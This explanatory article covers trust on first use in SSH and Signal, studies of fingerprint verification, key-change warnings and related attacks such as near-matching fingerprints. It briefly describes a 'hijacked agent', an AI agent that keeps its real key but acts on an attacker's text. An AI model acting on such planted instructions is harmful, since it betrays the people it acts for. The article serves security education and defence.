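# Trust on First Use and How AI Agents Should Handle Unfamiliar Counterparties

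## What is trust on first use, and what does it protect against?

Trust on first use (TOFU) is a rule for dealing with a counterparty (the person, server or agent at the other end of a connection) when there is no prior way of telling who it is. A program accepts whatever key the counterparty presents at first contact, stores it, and raises a warning if the same name later comes with a different key. The rule spread with SSH (Secure Shell), the standard tool for logging in to remote computers, and messaging apps such as Signal apply a version of it to people. AI agents, which use a language model and tools to act on someone's behalf, now have a similar problem because they receive messages from unfamiliar people and agents.

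### A first connection

Suppose Ana rents a server and logs in to it for the first time from a café. The server has two keys. Its private key never leaves the machine, and its public key goes to anyone who connects. Only the private key can decrypt what a sender has encrypted with the public one. Ylönen (1996), in *SSH*, described how the program uses this. Ana's client, the SSH program on her laptop, receives the public key, makes up a random 256-bit number, encrypts the number with that key and sends it back. From then on both sides encrypt their traffic with the number. If a correctly encrypted confirmation arrives, the machine at the other end must have decrypted the number, so it must hold the private key. (In current versions the server signs something instead, which proves the same thing.)

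This shows only that the machine holds the private half of the key it has just sent, not that the key belongs to Ana's server. Somebody who controls the café's router can answer in the server's place with their own key pair, and open a second connection to the real server while posing as Ana. This is a man-in-the-middle attack. The interceptor can read everything that passes, including Ana's password if she types one. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) explains why the interceptor cannot just relay the server's real public key: without the matching private key, they could neither decrypt nor sign what follows. They have to send a false key instead, and anyone who already had the real one could spot the difference.

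Public keys are too long to compare by eye, so SSH computes a fingerprint, a short code derived from the key. In OpenSSH, a widely used version of the program, it is a string of 43 letters, digits and symbols. Ana could ring the hosting company and ask someone to read out the server's fingerprint. The telephone would be an independent channel, a route that the attacker on the café's network does not control. Ylonen and Lonvick also suggest secured web pages and pieces of paper, though people may not take the trouble to check.

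### The rule and its three outcomes

TOFU lets Ana get to work without the phone call. Her client keeps a file that links each server name to the key it accepted for that name, and such a stored link is a pin. On every connection the client looks up the name that Ana typed and compares keys. Neef and Wisiol (2022), in *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?*, set out what can happen next in OpenSSH:

1. The name has a pin and the key matches it. The client connects without comment.
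2. The name is new. The client prints the fingerprint, tells Ana that it cannot establish the server's authenticity, and asks whether to go on. If she types "yes", it stores the key as the pin for that name and connects.
3. The name has a pin but the key differs. The client prints a large warning in capitals and breaks off. To get any further Ana has to delete or correct the pin herself.

The warning in the third case lists two possible explanations: someone may be intercepting the connection, or the server's key may simply have changed. The client cannot tell which is true, and deciding how to respond is also hard.

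The whole scheme depends on the second case. If an interceptor is present at that moment, the client pins a false key and treats it as the true one from then on. Otherwise, the client has the right key and can recognise any substitute.

SSH's encryption defeats an eavesdropper who only records traffic, even if the client never compares keys. The pinned key is meant to stop active attackers, who put themselves on the path and impersonate the server.

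### Continuity and identity

A matching pin shows continuity, meaning that the counterparty holds the same private key as the counterparty on the first visit. It is not evidence of identity, such as whether the key holder is Ana's hosting company, her bank, or her colleague. It is also not evidence of honesty, because a swindler who keeps the same key for ten years will match the pin on every visit.

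*"Weak" enrollment models* (Nikander, 2003) quotes a mailing-list exchange in which the internet engineer Russ Housley wrote that, once the first transaction has delivered the key, a user can be sure of dealing with "the same party, even if it is not the right party". Housley also noted that an attacker must therefore be present from the very beginning or be permanently locked out.

Pham and Aura's *Security Analysis of Leap-of-Faith Protocols* (2011) compares SSH with a similar-looking system, an online forum that gives each username to whoever asks first. The forum itself decides who owns a name, so the first claimant cannot be the wrong one. With SSH, the internet's naming system has already assigned the server's name to someone, so the key that a client pins on first use can be the wrong one, and a patient user could in principle find that out.

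Some tasks only require knowing that the counterparty is the same one as before. A seller who wants to keep dealing with the buyer who paid last month doesn't need to know the buyer's legal identity. Paying an invoice from "the landlord" is different because the money should reach a particular person, and even if the key has never changed, it may not have been the landlord's in the first place.

### The arithmetic, and where it bends

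How much does a pin buy? Suppose an interceptor sits on each of Ana's connections with probability p, independently of all the others. A single connection is clean with probability 1 − p, and n connections are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Without pins, the chance of at least one interception is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A client that pins the first key it sees and refuses any changed key will disconnect if someone intercepts a later connection, because the interceptor must present a different key. Only the first connection is vulnerable, so the chance of interception falls to p, however large n is. As an illustration, if p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance is 63% without a pin and 0.1% with one.

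Ana should still expect to meet an interceptor about once over the 999 later connections, but she gets an error message instead of losing a password. This protection depends on refusing the connection, so if she overrides every warning, her chance of losing a password returns to 63%.

The risk of accepting a false pin grows with the number of first contacts. If each first contact has a 0.1% chance of producing a false pin, a client that meets 50 different servers has about a 4.9% chance of accepting at least one. Losing pins also adds to the risk, because the client must repeat those first contacts. Pham and Aura note that a disk failure or a reinstallation tends to wipe out many pins at once.

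The formula's weakest assumption is that interceptors appear at random. A competent attacker would rather choose the moment, and some first contacts are easy to predict. Pham and Aura give two examples, the start of the university year, when new students log in for the first time, and the days after an administrator announces that a server has lost its private key and has a new one. In the second case, every user makes a new first contact within a short, publicly known period.

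SSH has some protection against this kind of targeting, partly by design. Someone watching the network cannot tell a first SSH connection from a later one, so an attacker on an open wireless network must intercept everyone or no one. Intercepting everyone sets off warnings on every laptop that already has the right pin. Most people's laptops have also probably made their first connections at home or at work before they reach the café, so p may be lower than average on the networks where it matters.

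Other designs have done worse. The Host Identity Protocol, which uses a key as each machine's name, leaves a field visibly empty when one machine does not yet know the other's key, so anyone on the network path can see that this is a first contact. When Pham and Aura examined Firefox, it fetched a website's certificate a second time after the user decided to make an exception for it. An attacker who noticed the pause while the user was deciding could substitute a false certificate in the second fetch.

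The largest difference is who can start the conversation. In SSH the client always does, and only the client makes a leap of faith, so an attacker has to wait for Ana to connect. Pham and Aura also analyze designs where either side can open a connection and the receiving side stores the pin. In those designs, the attacker doesn't need to be on the path. It can write first under someone else's name, and the receiver pins the wrong key before the real party makes contact, so the attacker can more or less choose p. An email inbox is open to strangers in this way, and so is an AI agent that accepts messages from anyone.

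After planting a false pin, the interceptor has to intercept every later connection to avoid detection, which is hard if Ana moves around. If one connection reaches the real server, its key won't match the false pin and the warning will appear. The warning makes the real server look like the intruder, and Pham and Aura observe that the client may end up rejecting the real server. To make interception harder, they suggest that the client could contact the server again at random times after the first contact to see whether it gets the same key. An attacker who doesn't know when these probes will come cannot intercept them all.

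An attacker who captures the first contact and never leaves gets all 1,000 sessions. Without pins, Ana can expect to lose one of her 1,000 sessions. With pins, she has a 0.1% chance of losing all 1,000 to such an attacker, which is also one session on average. Against this attacker, pinning leaves the average loss unchanged but concentrates it on very few people, who may not find out for a long time.

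### How the idea developed

Ylönen released SSH in July 1995. Its predecessors, such as telnet and rlogin, sent passwords across the network in readable form, and eavesdroppers collected them. *The SSH (Secure Shell) Remote Login Protocol* (Ylonen, 1995), the first written specification, already required the client to authenticate the server at the start of every connection, to stop man-in-the-middle attacks and attackers who misdirect traffic. Another aim was to make the software as easy as possible for ordinary users. These two aims conflict at first contact, because the client has no key to check against. According to the 1996 paper, the program would normally accept an unknown server's key and store it, since this made SSH "usable in practice in most environments". A public key infrastructure (a system of authorities that certify whose key is whose) would replace this approach once one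 had been built. By June 1996 SSH was in use at thousands of sites, perhaps tens of thousands, in at least 50 countries.

Ten years later, Ylonen and Lonvick were still waiting for that infrastructure, and their standard gives mixed advice on TOFU. They call use without a reliable link between server and key "inherently insecure" and advise against it. But they also give accepting a key, saving it and comparing it on later connections as an example of a reasonable strategy, and they defend the option of skipping the check, arguing that security nobody uses improves nothing. The stopgap remained in use, and Neef and Wisiol cite a count of close to 21 million SSH services on the internet in May 2022.

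A different line of work started with household and hospital devices. In *The Resurrecting Duckling* (1999), Stajano and Anderson asked how a new device could learn to obey its buyer's remote control and ignore the neighbour's without a central server. In their design, the device accepts the first party that sends it a secret key as its owner. It keeps that owner until "death" erases the key, after which it can imprint on someone else. The idea comes from the zoologist Konrad Lorenz's description of ducklings, which take the first moving, noisy thing they see for their mother.

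This adds two things that SSH lacked. First, an electrical contact carries the secret between the devices when they first connect, so nobody can be in the middle and there is no doubt about which two devices are involved. Second, the relationship has a planned end. A hospital thermometer erases the secret it shares with its doctor when it goes back into the bowl of disinfectant. A device that thieves might want erases its secret only at the owner's command, and the manufacturer can hold a master password in case the owner loses the key. Stajano and Anderson also separate controlling a device from communicating with it. The thermometer may report a temperature to any device on the ward that requests it, but only its owner can change its settings.

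The 2002 workshop paper *Weak Authentication*, by Arkko and Nikander, gave a name to SSH and related methods, which it treated as ways to authenticate strangers without a trusted third party. Pham and Aura call the underlying principle temporal separation, meaning that a party can check that its current peer is the same one it dealt with earlier, even if it never learned who that peer was. Arkko came to regret the name "weak authentication", arguing in *About the HIP security model* that weak and "strong" methods differ more in type than in strength, and that "strong" methods can prove the wrong thing. For example, proving ownership of an email address does not give the owner the right to receive all the traffic meant for some machine on the network.

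Dukhovni (2014), in *Opportunistic Security*, supplied the definition of TOFU that engineers now use. It means accepting and storing a key for a claimed identity without authenticating the claim. Later contacts are then safe from man-in-the-middle attacks, provided no such attack succeeded at the first contact. Earlier designers had judged every scheme against full protection, and TOFU fell short. Dukhovni instead compares it with no protection, so any encryption counts as a gain. But Dukhovni adds that an explicit security policy always takes precedence, that many kinds of data are too sensitive for this approach, and that software must not present an unauthenticated connection to users as an authenticated one.

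### Four kinds of impersonation

Dukhovni's definition covers one attacker, the man in the middle. A counterparty can be an impostor in other ways, and a pin does little to protect against most of them.

| Kind of impersonation | What the attacker does | What the pin check finds | Does the pin catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key substitution | Puts their own key in place of the real one | A changed key, or a new name if this is the first contact | Yes, after an honest first contact |
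| Look-alike contact | Opens a new account under a familiar name | A new name | No |
| Account takeover | Gains control of the real account, or adds a device to it | A match, or a changed key if the takeover created one | Sometimes |
| Hijacked agent | Gets an agent that still holds its real key to follow the attacker's instructions | A match | No |

The look-alike succeeds because the pin is tied to an account or address, while people read the display name. The software treats the new account like any other unfamiliar one, so the second of the three outcomes applies, even though the user sees the name "Mum".

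Trust on first use can reveal an account takeover only if the key changes. An intruder who breaks into Ana's server can copy its private key and then pass every check, an exception Ylonen and Lonvick mention when they discuss man-in-the-middle attacks. On a messaging app, someone who registers the victim's phone number on a new phone usually has to create a new key, and the victim's contacts can then get a warning.

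The hijacked agent is the newest of the four, though Stajano and Anderson described a version of it with their example of a thermometer. A thermometer that has been tampered with to report false temperatures can still hold the right key. Imprinting does not protect against this, so they turned to dated calibration certificates and sealed casings that a forger could not reproduce intact. Similarly, an AI agent can read an attacker's text and act on it while its key stays the same.

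## Do people check an identity at first contact?

As far as anyone can tell, people rarely check an identity at first contact, and those who try often get it wrong. SSH and Signal both let users compare fingerprints over an independent channel before they rely on a new key.

### What SSH and Signal ask of the user

When Ana's client connects to an unknown server, she can answer its prompt with yes, no, or a fingerprint. OpenSSH's *release 8.0* (2019) added the third option, which lets Ana paste in a fingerprint she got elsewhere so that the client can compare it with that of the key it has just received. In *Bug 2131*, OpenSSH developer Damien Miller describes a later change that makes the prompt list any other names under which the client has already stored the same key. This helps when Ana reaches an old server under a new name, because an interceptor could not use that server's key.

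Signal opens a new chat without interrupting Ana, and the check is on a separate screen that she may never visit. Signal's own server hands out users' public keys, so the interceptor to worry about is someone who controls or has broken into that server. The screen shows a safety number of 60 digits, in twelve blocks of five, and a QR code with the same information. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie, 2023) explains that each half of the number is a fingerprint of one person's long-term key. Both phones therefore show the same 60 digits if nobody has substituted a key.

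If Ana and her contact are in the same room, one of them scans the other's QR code and the app compares the numbers. This used to take two scans. According to Signal's *Safety number updates*, the code also contains both users' identifiers, so the app can tell when someone has scanned the wrong contact's code. If they are apart, they can read the digits out over the phone or send them through another app. *SOAP* (Linker and Basin, 2024) lists the remaining options on the Android screen. Ana can copy a number she has received and let Signal compare it with its own, or she can mark the conversation as verified without comparing anything.

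### SSH users and the help desk

*Do Users Verify SSH Keys?* (Gutmann, 2011) describes a field experiment, planned but never run, to see how many SSH users a near-matching key fingerprint would fool. Gutmann approached two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users. To get a base rate, he asked the support staff how many users had phoned or emailed to verify a server's key when it changed over the past several years. The staff couldn't recall or find a record of a single case. Testing near-matching fingerprints would have revealed nothing, since users did not seem to check even completely different ones.

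This evidence comes from the memory of support staff at two organisations rather than from measurement. Some users may have asked a colleague or looked at a web page without the help desk knowing. But Gutmann asked about changed keys, which trigger SSH's most alarming message, and people who ignored that message are unlikely to have called about the milder prompt for a new server.

Near-matching fingerprints are a way of fooling the rare user who does look. The attacker generates one key after another until the fingerprint of one resembles the real one. Gutmann prints a pair for the same test server, in the older format of 32 hexadecimal digits. With the middle left out, they look like this:

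```
real:   86:9c:cc:c7 ... fa:db:d7
false:  86:9c:cc:d7 ... ba:dd:d7
```

The two fingerprints have the same first six digits and the same last two. In all, 17 of the 32 digits match, compared with about two for a random pair. Matching all 32 would take around 2^128 attempts, which is infeasible, but matching the eight at the ends takes only about 2^32, or four billion. Each attempt also takes little computation, because the false key has to work but doesn't have to be secure.

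Gutmann also describes an attack on the pin lookup. SSH had two incompatible protocol versions, and their keys had different fingerprints. An interception tool reported a different version from the one the real server used. The client had no pinned key for that version, so it showed the mild prompt for a new key instead of the severe warning about a changed one. Users who habitually typed "yes" at that prompt then let the interceptor in.

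OpenSSH's *Release Notes* (2026) describe the program as an implementation of version 2, so this trick no longer works. But the mistake behind it is easy to repeat. The client looked up its pin under a label that the other side could choose, so an attacker could appear new rather than changed.

### Comparing safety numbers

Messaging apps have been studied more in the laboratory. In *When SIGNAL hits the Fan* (2016), Schröder, Huber and colleagues gave 28 computer science students in Vienna phones with Signal installed and had them chat with "Bob", an experimenter in another room. Partway through, the researchers launched a real man-in-the-middle attack. The students were asked to verify Bob's identity and told that they could call him into the room at any time.

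Twenty-one of the 28 students failed to compare the keys correctly, and 13 of those believed they had succeeded. Six thought that accepting Bob's new key in an error message had verified him. Four had met him in person or asked him questions. One asked over the chat whether Bob thought the chat was secure, but an impostor could have answered. Seven students compared the keys and saw that they didn't match, but only three of them suspected an attack. Three others thought the app was broken.

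These students also had help. In a pilot, the researchers asked six members of their own research groups to "verify" their partner without explaining where to look, and none found the feature.

Signal then showed a separate hexadecimal fingerprint for each person's key, which it later replaced with a safety number. In *How Safe Is Safety Number?*, Bicakci, Altuncu and colleagues (2018) tested both formats on 42 participants and found that people verified keys more successfully and faster with the safety number.

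A better format doesn't help people who don't know they should compare anything. Linker and Basin report that, across several experiments, about 15–25% of participants authenticated their partner successfully without explicit instructions, and 75–80% did so with them. In one of these experiments, only around half said they would do it again, even after hearing why it mattered. These studies all steered participants towards the check. *Sounds Good?* (2024), a paper on exchanging contact details in groups, cites six earlier works for its claim that people almost never perform the check outside the laboratory.

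Shirvanian, Saxena and George (2017), in *On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications*, tested how often people who do compare the numbers miss a wrong one. They recruited 25 students, warned them about the attack and asked them to be careful. Each student judged five codes by each of six methods. Two codes were right, and the other three were wrong in a single character, in one block, or throughout. The exception was pictures, where the researchers couldn't control the size of the difference.

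| Method | Wrong codes accepted | Right codes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| QR code, side by side | 1.3% | 0% |
| Picture, side by side | 2.7% | 0% |
| 60 digits, side by side | 2.7% | 0% |
| 48 digits, read out over a call | 26.5% | 0% |
| Picture, sent by text message | 13.0% | 18.9% |
| 60 digits, sent by text message | 40.0% | 22.9% |

The same 60 digits gave an error rate about fifteen times as high when the students were apart. Side by side, they could look at two screens together. With a text message they had to switch between two apps on one phone and carry the digits in their heads. The rate also depended heavily on how wrong the code was. For digits sent by text, students accepted 60% of the codes that differed in one digit and 7% of those that differed throughout. (The lone QR error came from a participant who reported a match after the app had reported a mismatch.)

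Turner and colleagues tested the effect of number length by asking 162 online participants to compare numbers shown side by side on two simulated phone screens. Each person saw 20 pairs: 12 identical, four random and four near matches, which differed only in one block of five digits just past the middle. People accepted 13.2% of the near matches at 20 digits, 30.9% at 40 and 43.5% at 60, the length Signal uses. At 60 digits, 31% of participants accepted all four near matches. The researchers excluded anyone who accepted a random pair, so these results come from participants who were paying attention.

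In experiments, people missed 35% of attacks when they had 48 digits to check and 6.3% when they had 34. Kainda and colleagues' 30 participants missed none when they had six.

The 43.5% error rate overstates the practical risk, because such a near match is extremely hard to produce. The attacker has to find a key whose fingerprint agrees with the real one in 25 of its 30 digits, and Signal slows each attempt by repeating the hash calculation 5,200 times. That takes 10^25 × 5,200, or about 2^95, hash computations, which is more than anyone can do. An attacker who could compute 2^60 hashes might match about 14 digits, which leaves more than three blocks wrong. Neither experiment tested that case, but the error rate is probably nearer to the 7% for entirely wrong codes than to the 43.5%. Turner and colleagues are more cautious and say that designers should credit the safety number with about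 96 bits of security instead of the intended 112.

If the number is sent by text message, an attacker who can alter part of that message can produce a near match without the work of searching for a similar key. The second channel is then no longer independent, and an attacker who fully controlled it could make the numbers match exactly.

People also take shortcuts that these experiments didn't allow. In the mailing-list thread *Question regarding Whatsapp/Signal Safety Numbers*, Breitmoser (2017) replied to someone who had overheard a group of friends trying out Signal and deciding to read out only some of the safety number's digits. This can leave one key unchecked. If Ana reads out only the half that comes from her own key, her friend can check that his phone has the right key for her, but she can't check the key her phone has for him.

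### Recognising a person instead of a number

Since people are bad at comparing digits, some researchers have asked them to recognise a face or an account instead. Vaziripour, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *I Don't Even Have to Bother Them!*, built a version of Signal that links each user to their social media accounts. In the full design, the app posts the user's public key on those accounts. A user confirms that the profiles belong to their friend, and the app checks that the key posted there matches the one supplied by Signal's server. An attacker would have to control the server and all the linked accounts.

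The researchers brought in 21 pairs of people and asked each pair to exchange a fake tax form, without explaining the identity check or telling anyone to do it. A red bar below the conversation had a prompt to do the check by QR code, phone call or social media. Of the 42 participants, 28 completed a check before exchanging the form and ten never tried. The other four chose the phone call and set the switch to "verified" without comparing the numbers.

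A prominent prompt evidently helps. In an earlier experiment by the same group, a redesign of Signal's screens raised the success rate from 30% to 90%, though those participants had a small cash incentive to think about security.

Participants took 34 seconds on average to check the social media profiles. This was the most popular method, both in the laboratory and among 421 online survey respondents, but also the least trusted. The researchers never staged an attack, so they couldn't measure whether people would spot a false profile. They doubted that people would, because participants spent so little time looking.

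In *Stress Testing Social Media Authentication Ceremonies of End-to-End Encrypted Messaging*, Alatawi, Rahaman and Saxena (2026) staged an attack by the messaging service itself. The service supplies a false key, along with links to false accounts that advertise the same key and copy the real person's name and picture. Thirty participants, most of whom reported proficient security skills, accepted 93% of the false profiles, 96% of the genuine ones, and only 2% of profiles that showed somebody else. They took about 31 seconds over genuine and false profiles alike, so haste doesn't explain why they accepted the false ones.

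That result was almost inevitable, because the app displayed only a name and a picture, and the attacker had copied both. The researchers had also created the "genuine" accounts themselves, whereas a real account with ten years of posts would have given a suspicious participant more to go on. But their argument doesn't depend on the 93%. A dishonest service can defeat any such check unless the screen shows something the service can't forge or something the user can compare with what they already know. Ana may well know her sister's accounts, but she has nothing to compare if the contact is someone she has never dealt with.

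### Short authentication strings

Long numbers cause many of these errors, and they aren't necessary in a live conversation. ZRTP, a protocol for encrypted phone calls, has the two phones agree on a new key and then compute a short authentication string from the public values they exchanged. The callers read the string to each other. In one app, it is two words.

Suppose Mallory sits between Ana and Bob and runs a separate key exchange with each. The two phones then compute their strings from different values, and Mallory needs the strings to match. A string of k bits has 2^k possible values, so a 20-bit string has 1,048,576, about as many as a six-digit number.

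If the phones simply sent each other their public values, Mallory could collect both before answering Ana. She would complete the exchange with Bob, work out which string his phone will display, and then try one false value after another until Ana's phone would display it too. Each try succeeds with probability 2^−20, so N tries succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 2^−20)^N.

She needs about a million tries on average. At 100,000 per second this takes around ten seconds, and the callers would notice only a slow connection.

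ZRTP prevents the search with a commitment. Ana's phone first sends a hash of its public value, a short digest that fixes the value without revealing it. Bob's phone replies with its own value. Ana's phone reveals its value only after receiving Bob's, and Bob's phone checks it against the hash. Mallory has to send Ana a false value before seeing Ana's, and commit to a false value for Bob before seeing Bob's. By the time she has seen both real values, both strings are fixed. They agree with probability 2^−20, or about one in a million, and more computing power doesn't improve her odds. To guess again, she has to attack another call. After 1,000 calls, her chance of succeeding even once is about 0.1%, and nearly every attempt will produce a mismatch that the callers can hear.

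Magic Wormhole, a program for sending files, reaches a similar result by a different method. The sender's computer displays a code made of a number and two words, and the receiver types it in. Both computers then use the code as a password in a type of key exchange that gives an eavesdropper no data for testing guesses. An interceptor gets one guess, and because the two words carry 16 bits, the chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 65,536. A wrong guess makes the transfer fail. The receiver can't skip the check, because the file won't arrive until they type the code.

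Signal can't easily copy either method. Ana can write to Bob while his phone is switched off, so the two phones have no live exchange in which to make commitments. Their long-term keys also stay the same for months or years. This gives an attacker plenty of time to search for a match, so the safety number has to be long.

Short strings have their own weakness because a caller has to recognise the voice reading them. Shirvanian and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which users accepted about 30% of attacked calls. The codes were mostly two to four words long, and the attacks included imitated voices.

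### What a program could do better

A program that compares two strings character by character would avoid many of these failures. It detects small differences, handles sixty digits as reliably as six, and can check every new contact. Alatawi and Saxena (2024), in *Automating Key Fingerprint Comparisons in Secure Mobile Messaging Apps*, added such a comparison to Signal. One person sends the safety number by text message or says it aloud on a call, and the other person's phone captures and checks it. The modified app made no errors, even when the numbers differed in a single digit. The result for spoken digits is rough, because one wrongly transcribed digit would make the app reject a genuine contact, and each method had only ten trials with matching numbers.

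Programs can also compare fingerprints incorrectly. When OpenSSH first accepted pasted fingerprints, it ignored case when comparing them. A user noticed in 2020, and Miller fixed the bug in version 8.4. It did little harm because ignoring case removes about 35 of the fingerprint's 256 bits, and the remaining 221 are still far too many for anyone to search.

Getting the true value to the program is harder. Alatawi and Saxena's app depends on the text message or call being genuine, and they excluded imitated voices from their analysis. OpenSSH's third answer requires a person to paste in a fingerprint obtained elsewhere. In a *Feature request* (2020) to OpenSSH, a user who already knew a server's fingerprint complained that the prompt was hard to automate.

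A script that copied the fingerprint out of the prompt and pasted it back as the answer would pass the comparison every time, even when an interceptor had supplied the key. An AI agent makes the same mistake if it asks a new counterparty to confirm its own fingerprint in the same chat the agent is trying to verify.

An agent logging in to a rented server can check the server's key if its owner gives it the fingerprint in advance, or if it can look the fingerprint up on the hosting company's website over a separately authenticated connection. A messaging service can also publish its users' keys in a record that outsiders audit, as WhatsApp does and Signal now does with its automatic key verification, but this brings in a third party. Two agents that have just met online may have no such source. People can meet in person or recognise a voice, but the agents may have only the connection they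 are trying to check.

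## What should happen when a known key changes?

A program that detects a changed key can't distinguish an attack from a new phone, so its designers have to choose a response that is tolerable in both cases.

### Refuse, ask or inform

OpenSSH refuses to connect until Ana deletes or corrects the pin.

Signal used to be nearly as strict. Until November 2016, users had to approve every new key manually before they could send or receive more messages with that contact. Many users told Signal they wanted to know about changes without having to stop for them, so it added an optional "advisory" mode, which puts a notice in the conversation and lets messages continue. Engadget's *Signal tests changes to how users verify secure contacts* (2017) describes later refinements to this mode. The notice stays on the screen until the user has seen it, and if it appears just as the user sends a message, the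 app holds the message for approval. Users can also mark a contact as verified, after which any key change for that contact needs their approval, even in advisory mode.

That is still roughly the rule on Signal's help page. A key change also removes the contact's verified mark, and the app does not resend messages the contact had not yet received.

WhatsApp uses Signal's encryption protocol, but in 2017 it handled those undelivered messages differently.

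| Program and contact | Response to a changed key | Can the new key's holder read anything before the user reacts? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH, default setting | Prints a warning and disconnects | No |
| Signal, verified contact | Holds new messages until the user approves | No |
| Signal, ordinary contact | Shows a notice | Not old messages, but new ones if the user ignores the notice |
| WhatsApp in 2017 | Resends undelivered messages, then shows a notice if the user has enabled notices | Yes |

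### The WhatsApp dispute

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, used a lost phone to illustrate the problem. Suppose Ana sends Bob a message just after he drops his phone in a lake. The server stores the message, encrypted with a key that no longer exists. When Bob reinstalls the app on a new phone, it creates a new key. Signal would tell Ana that her message had not arrived and let her decide whether to send it again. WhatsApp's server passed Bob's new key to Ana's phone, which re-encrypted the message and sent it without asking her.

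Someone who controls the server can stage the same events while Bob still has his phone. They give Ana's phone a key of their own and receive a message they can read. Ana may get a notice, but only afterwards. The researcher Tobias Boelter demonstrated this at a hacker congress. His session page, *A Backdoor (/Bug?) in WhatsApp*, notes that WhatsApp had known about this behaviour since at least April 2016 and had not changed it. In January 2017 the Guardian called it a backdoor.

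Moxie Marlinspike, who co-wrote the encryption protocol, defended WhatsApp the same day in *There is no WhatsApp 'backdoor'* (moxie0, 2017), a post on Signal's blog. He pointed out that the phone would never re-encrypt a message after showing the double check mark for delivery, so an attacker could not ask for old conversations. This protection is weaker than it seems, because whoever controls the server also controls delivery. They could hold messages back for a while and then announce the false key, and Ana's only clue would be a missing second check mark.

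His better argument was that every interception risked exposure, because WhatsApp's server could not detect which users had switched on notices. If 5% of users have notices on and would investigate one, an attacker who intercepts 100 people has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of being caught by at least one of them, while an attacker who intercepts only one person has a 95% chance of going unnoticed. The design therefore deters mass surveillance much better than it protects a particular target.

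Marlinspike also argued that blocking messages until the user approved the new key could make things worse, because it would show the server who had the setting on. When someone really changed phones, the server could see which contacts' phones resent their messages at once and which paused, and an attacker could later target the contacts whose phones hadn't paused. This is a good objection if blocking is an option that only a few people turn on, and EFF wanted WhatsApp to offer it as an option. The objection has little force if the app blocks for everyone, because every phone would then pause.

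The argument against blocking messages for everyone is that some get lost. A sender may not see the failure for hours, and people who find an app unreliable can move to one with no end-to-end encryption. Arcieri made this argument in *Key rotation, user experience, and crypto reporting* for an app with a billion users, most of whom do not know what a cryptographic key is. EFF agreed that WhatsApp's choice was defensible and that "backdoor" was the wrong word, but still called the behaviour a vulnerability. It advised people whom one leaked message could endanger to consider other apps. The Guardian's readers' editor concluded in June 2017 that the paper had been wrong to report a backdoor, according to Mayhew in Press Gazette (2017). Security notices have remained optional, and WhatsApp's statement in King's College London's *WhatsApp still vulnerable to security flaws discovered almost a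 decade ago* (2025) describes them as something users can enable.

Both sides had the facts right but disagreed about which users' losses should determine the default. A late notice is some help to friends who are chatting, because they can stop before they say more, but much less help to someone who has just sent a password or a payment instruction.

### Why people learn to dismiss the warning

Suppose that 20% of contacts change keys each year for innocent reasons and that attackers substitute a key for 1 contact in 100,000. These are assumed figures, not measurements. Among a million contacts there are then 200,000 innocent changes a year and ten attacks. If every change produces a warning, the chance that a given warning signals an attack is

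10 / (200,000 + 10) ≈ 1 in 20,000.

The software has made no mistakes here and has caught all ten attacks, but its warnings are still almost useless for working out what is happening.

Someone with 50 contacts would see about ten warnings a year, but only one every 2,000 years, on average, would come from an attack. If each check takes 30 seconds, they would spend about 167 hours checking for every attack they caught. Most users would probably be right to skip the checks, unless an interception would hurt them more than losing a month's work. For a journalist whose contacts each face a 1-in-100 chance of attack per year, about 1 warning in 21 comes from an attack, and catching an attack takes around ten minutes of checking.

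Arcieri compares these prompts to the boy who cried wolf, but the villagers in that story eventually found out about the wolf. A competent interceptor passes the traffic along, so a user who dismisses a real warning sees the connection work as usual and never learns from experience to take the warnings seriously.

The attack rate also depends on how people respond to warnings. Attackers may leave most people alone partly because someone might check the key, and substituting keys would be safer for them if nobody did. A designer therefore can't justify removing the warning with the 1-in-20,000 figure, even if one person can reasonably ignore the warning on that basis.

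### Why scripts and cloud deployments switch checking off

Servers change keys far more often than friends change phones. *SSH Key Management Challenges and Requirements* (Ylonen, 2019) estimates that an organisation with 100,000 servers easily reinstalls 2,000 a day, and reinstalled servers typically come back with new keys. That makes 730,000 key changes a year. If attackers targeted 1 server in 100,000 each year, as in the example above, the organisation would have to find one attack among those changes.

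A person who gets the warning can phone someone, but an unattended overnight backup script just fails. Ylonen notes that strict checking can cut off access to servers and break business processes after a reinstallation. Cloud computing makes this worse because companies create and delete machines all day, and a new machine often gets an address that an old one used. The client still has the old machine's key pinned to that address, so it refuses to connect when the new machine presents a different key.

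Many administrators respond by setting the OpenSSH option StrictHostKeyChecking to "no". The client then stores unknown keys without asking and connects even when a key has changed. It still won't send a password to a server whose key has changed, according to the warning reproduced by Neef and Wisiol. Some scripts remove that protection too by having the client store its pins in a file that discards everything written to it. The client then treats every connection as a first contact and is no safer than one with no pins.

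A milder setting, "accept-new", stores unknown keys without asking but refuses changed ones. It suits a script that only needs to get past the first prompt, but the script will fail when someone reinstalls the server and its key changes.

Giving all the servers the same key also avoids warnings. Ylonen describes a very tech-savvy organisation where 30,000 machines shared one host key. Whatever the reason for sharing it, anyone who copied the private key from one of those machines could impersonate any of the others.

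### GitHub replaces its key

At about 05:00 UTC on 24 March 2023, GitHub replaced one of the keys that identify its server to the many developers who connect over SSH. GitHub explained in *We updated our RSA SSH host key* (2023) that the private half of the key had briefly appeared in a public repository, apparently by accident. It had no reason to think that anyone had misused the key. But anyone who had copied it and could intercept connections to GitHub could impersonate the server to every client that had pinned the key.

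Users who had pinned the old key then got OpenSSH's standard warning, "IT IS POSSIBLE THAT SOMEONE IS DOING SOMETHING NASTY!" Some may have seen it as early as 02:30, because the new key briefly appeared while GitHub was preparing the change. A developer of the Perl language asked colleagues whether GitHub had really changed its key, "or am I seeing a genuine man-in-middle attack, or what?" In *github changed ssh key?* (Mottram, 2023), a colleague replied within minutes with a link to GitHub's announcement.

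GitHub's announcement was a sensible way to learn of the change because it was on the company's website, which browsers authenticate by a separate system. It gave the new fingerprint and a command that fetched the new keys over the web. Users who compared fingerprints could tell GitHub from an interceptor, but those who merely deleted the old pin and typed "yes" at the next prompt were trusting a first contact again, on a day when a warning would not seem suspicious. Pham and Aura had described this opportunity for attackers twelve years earlier.

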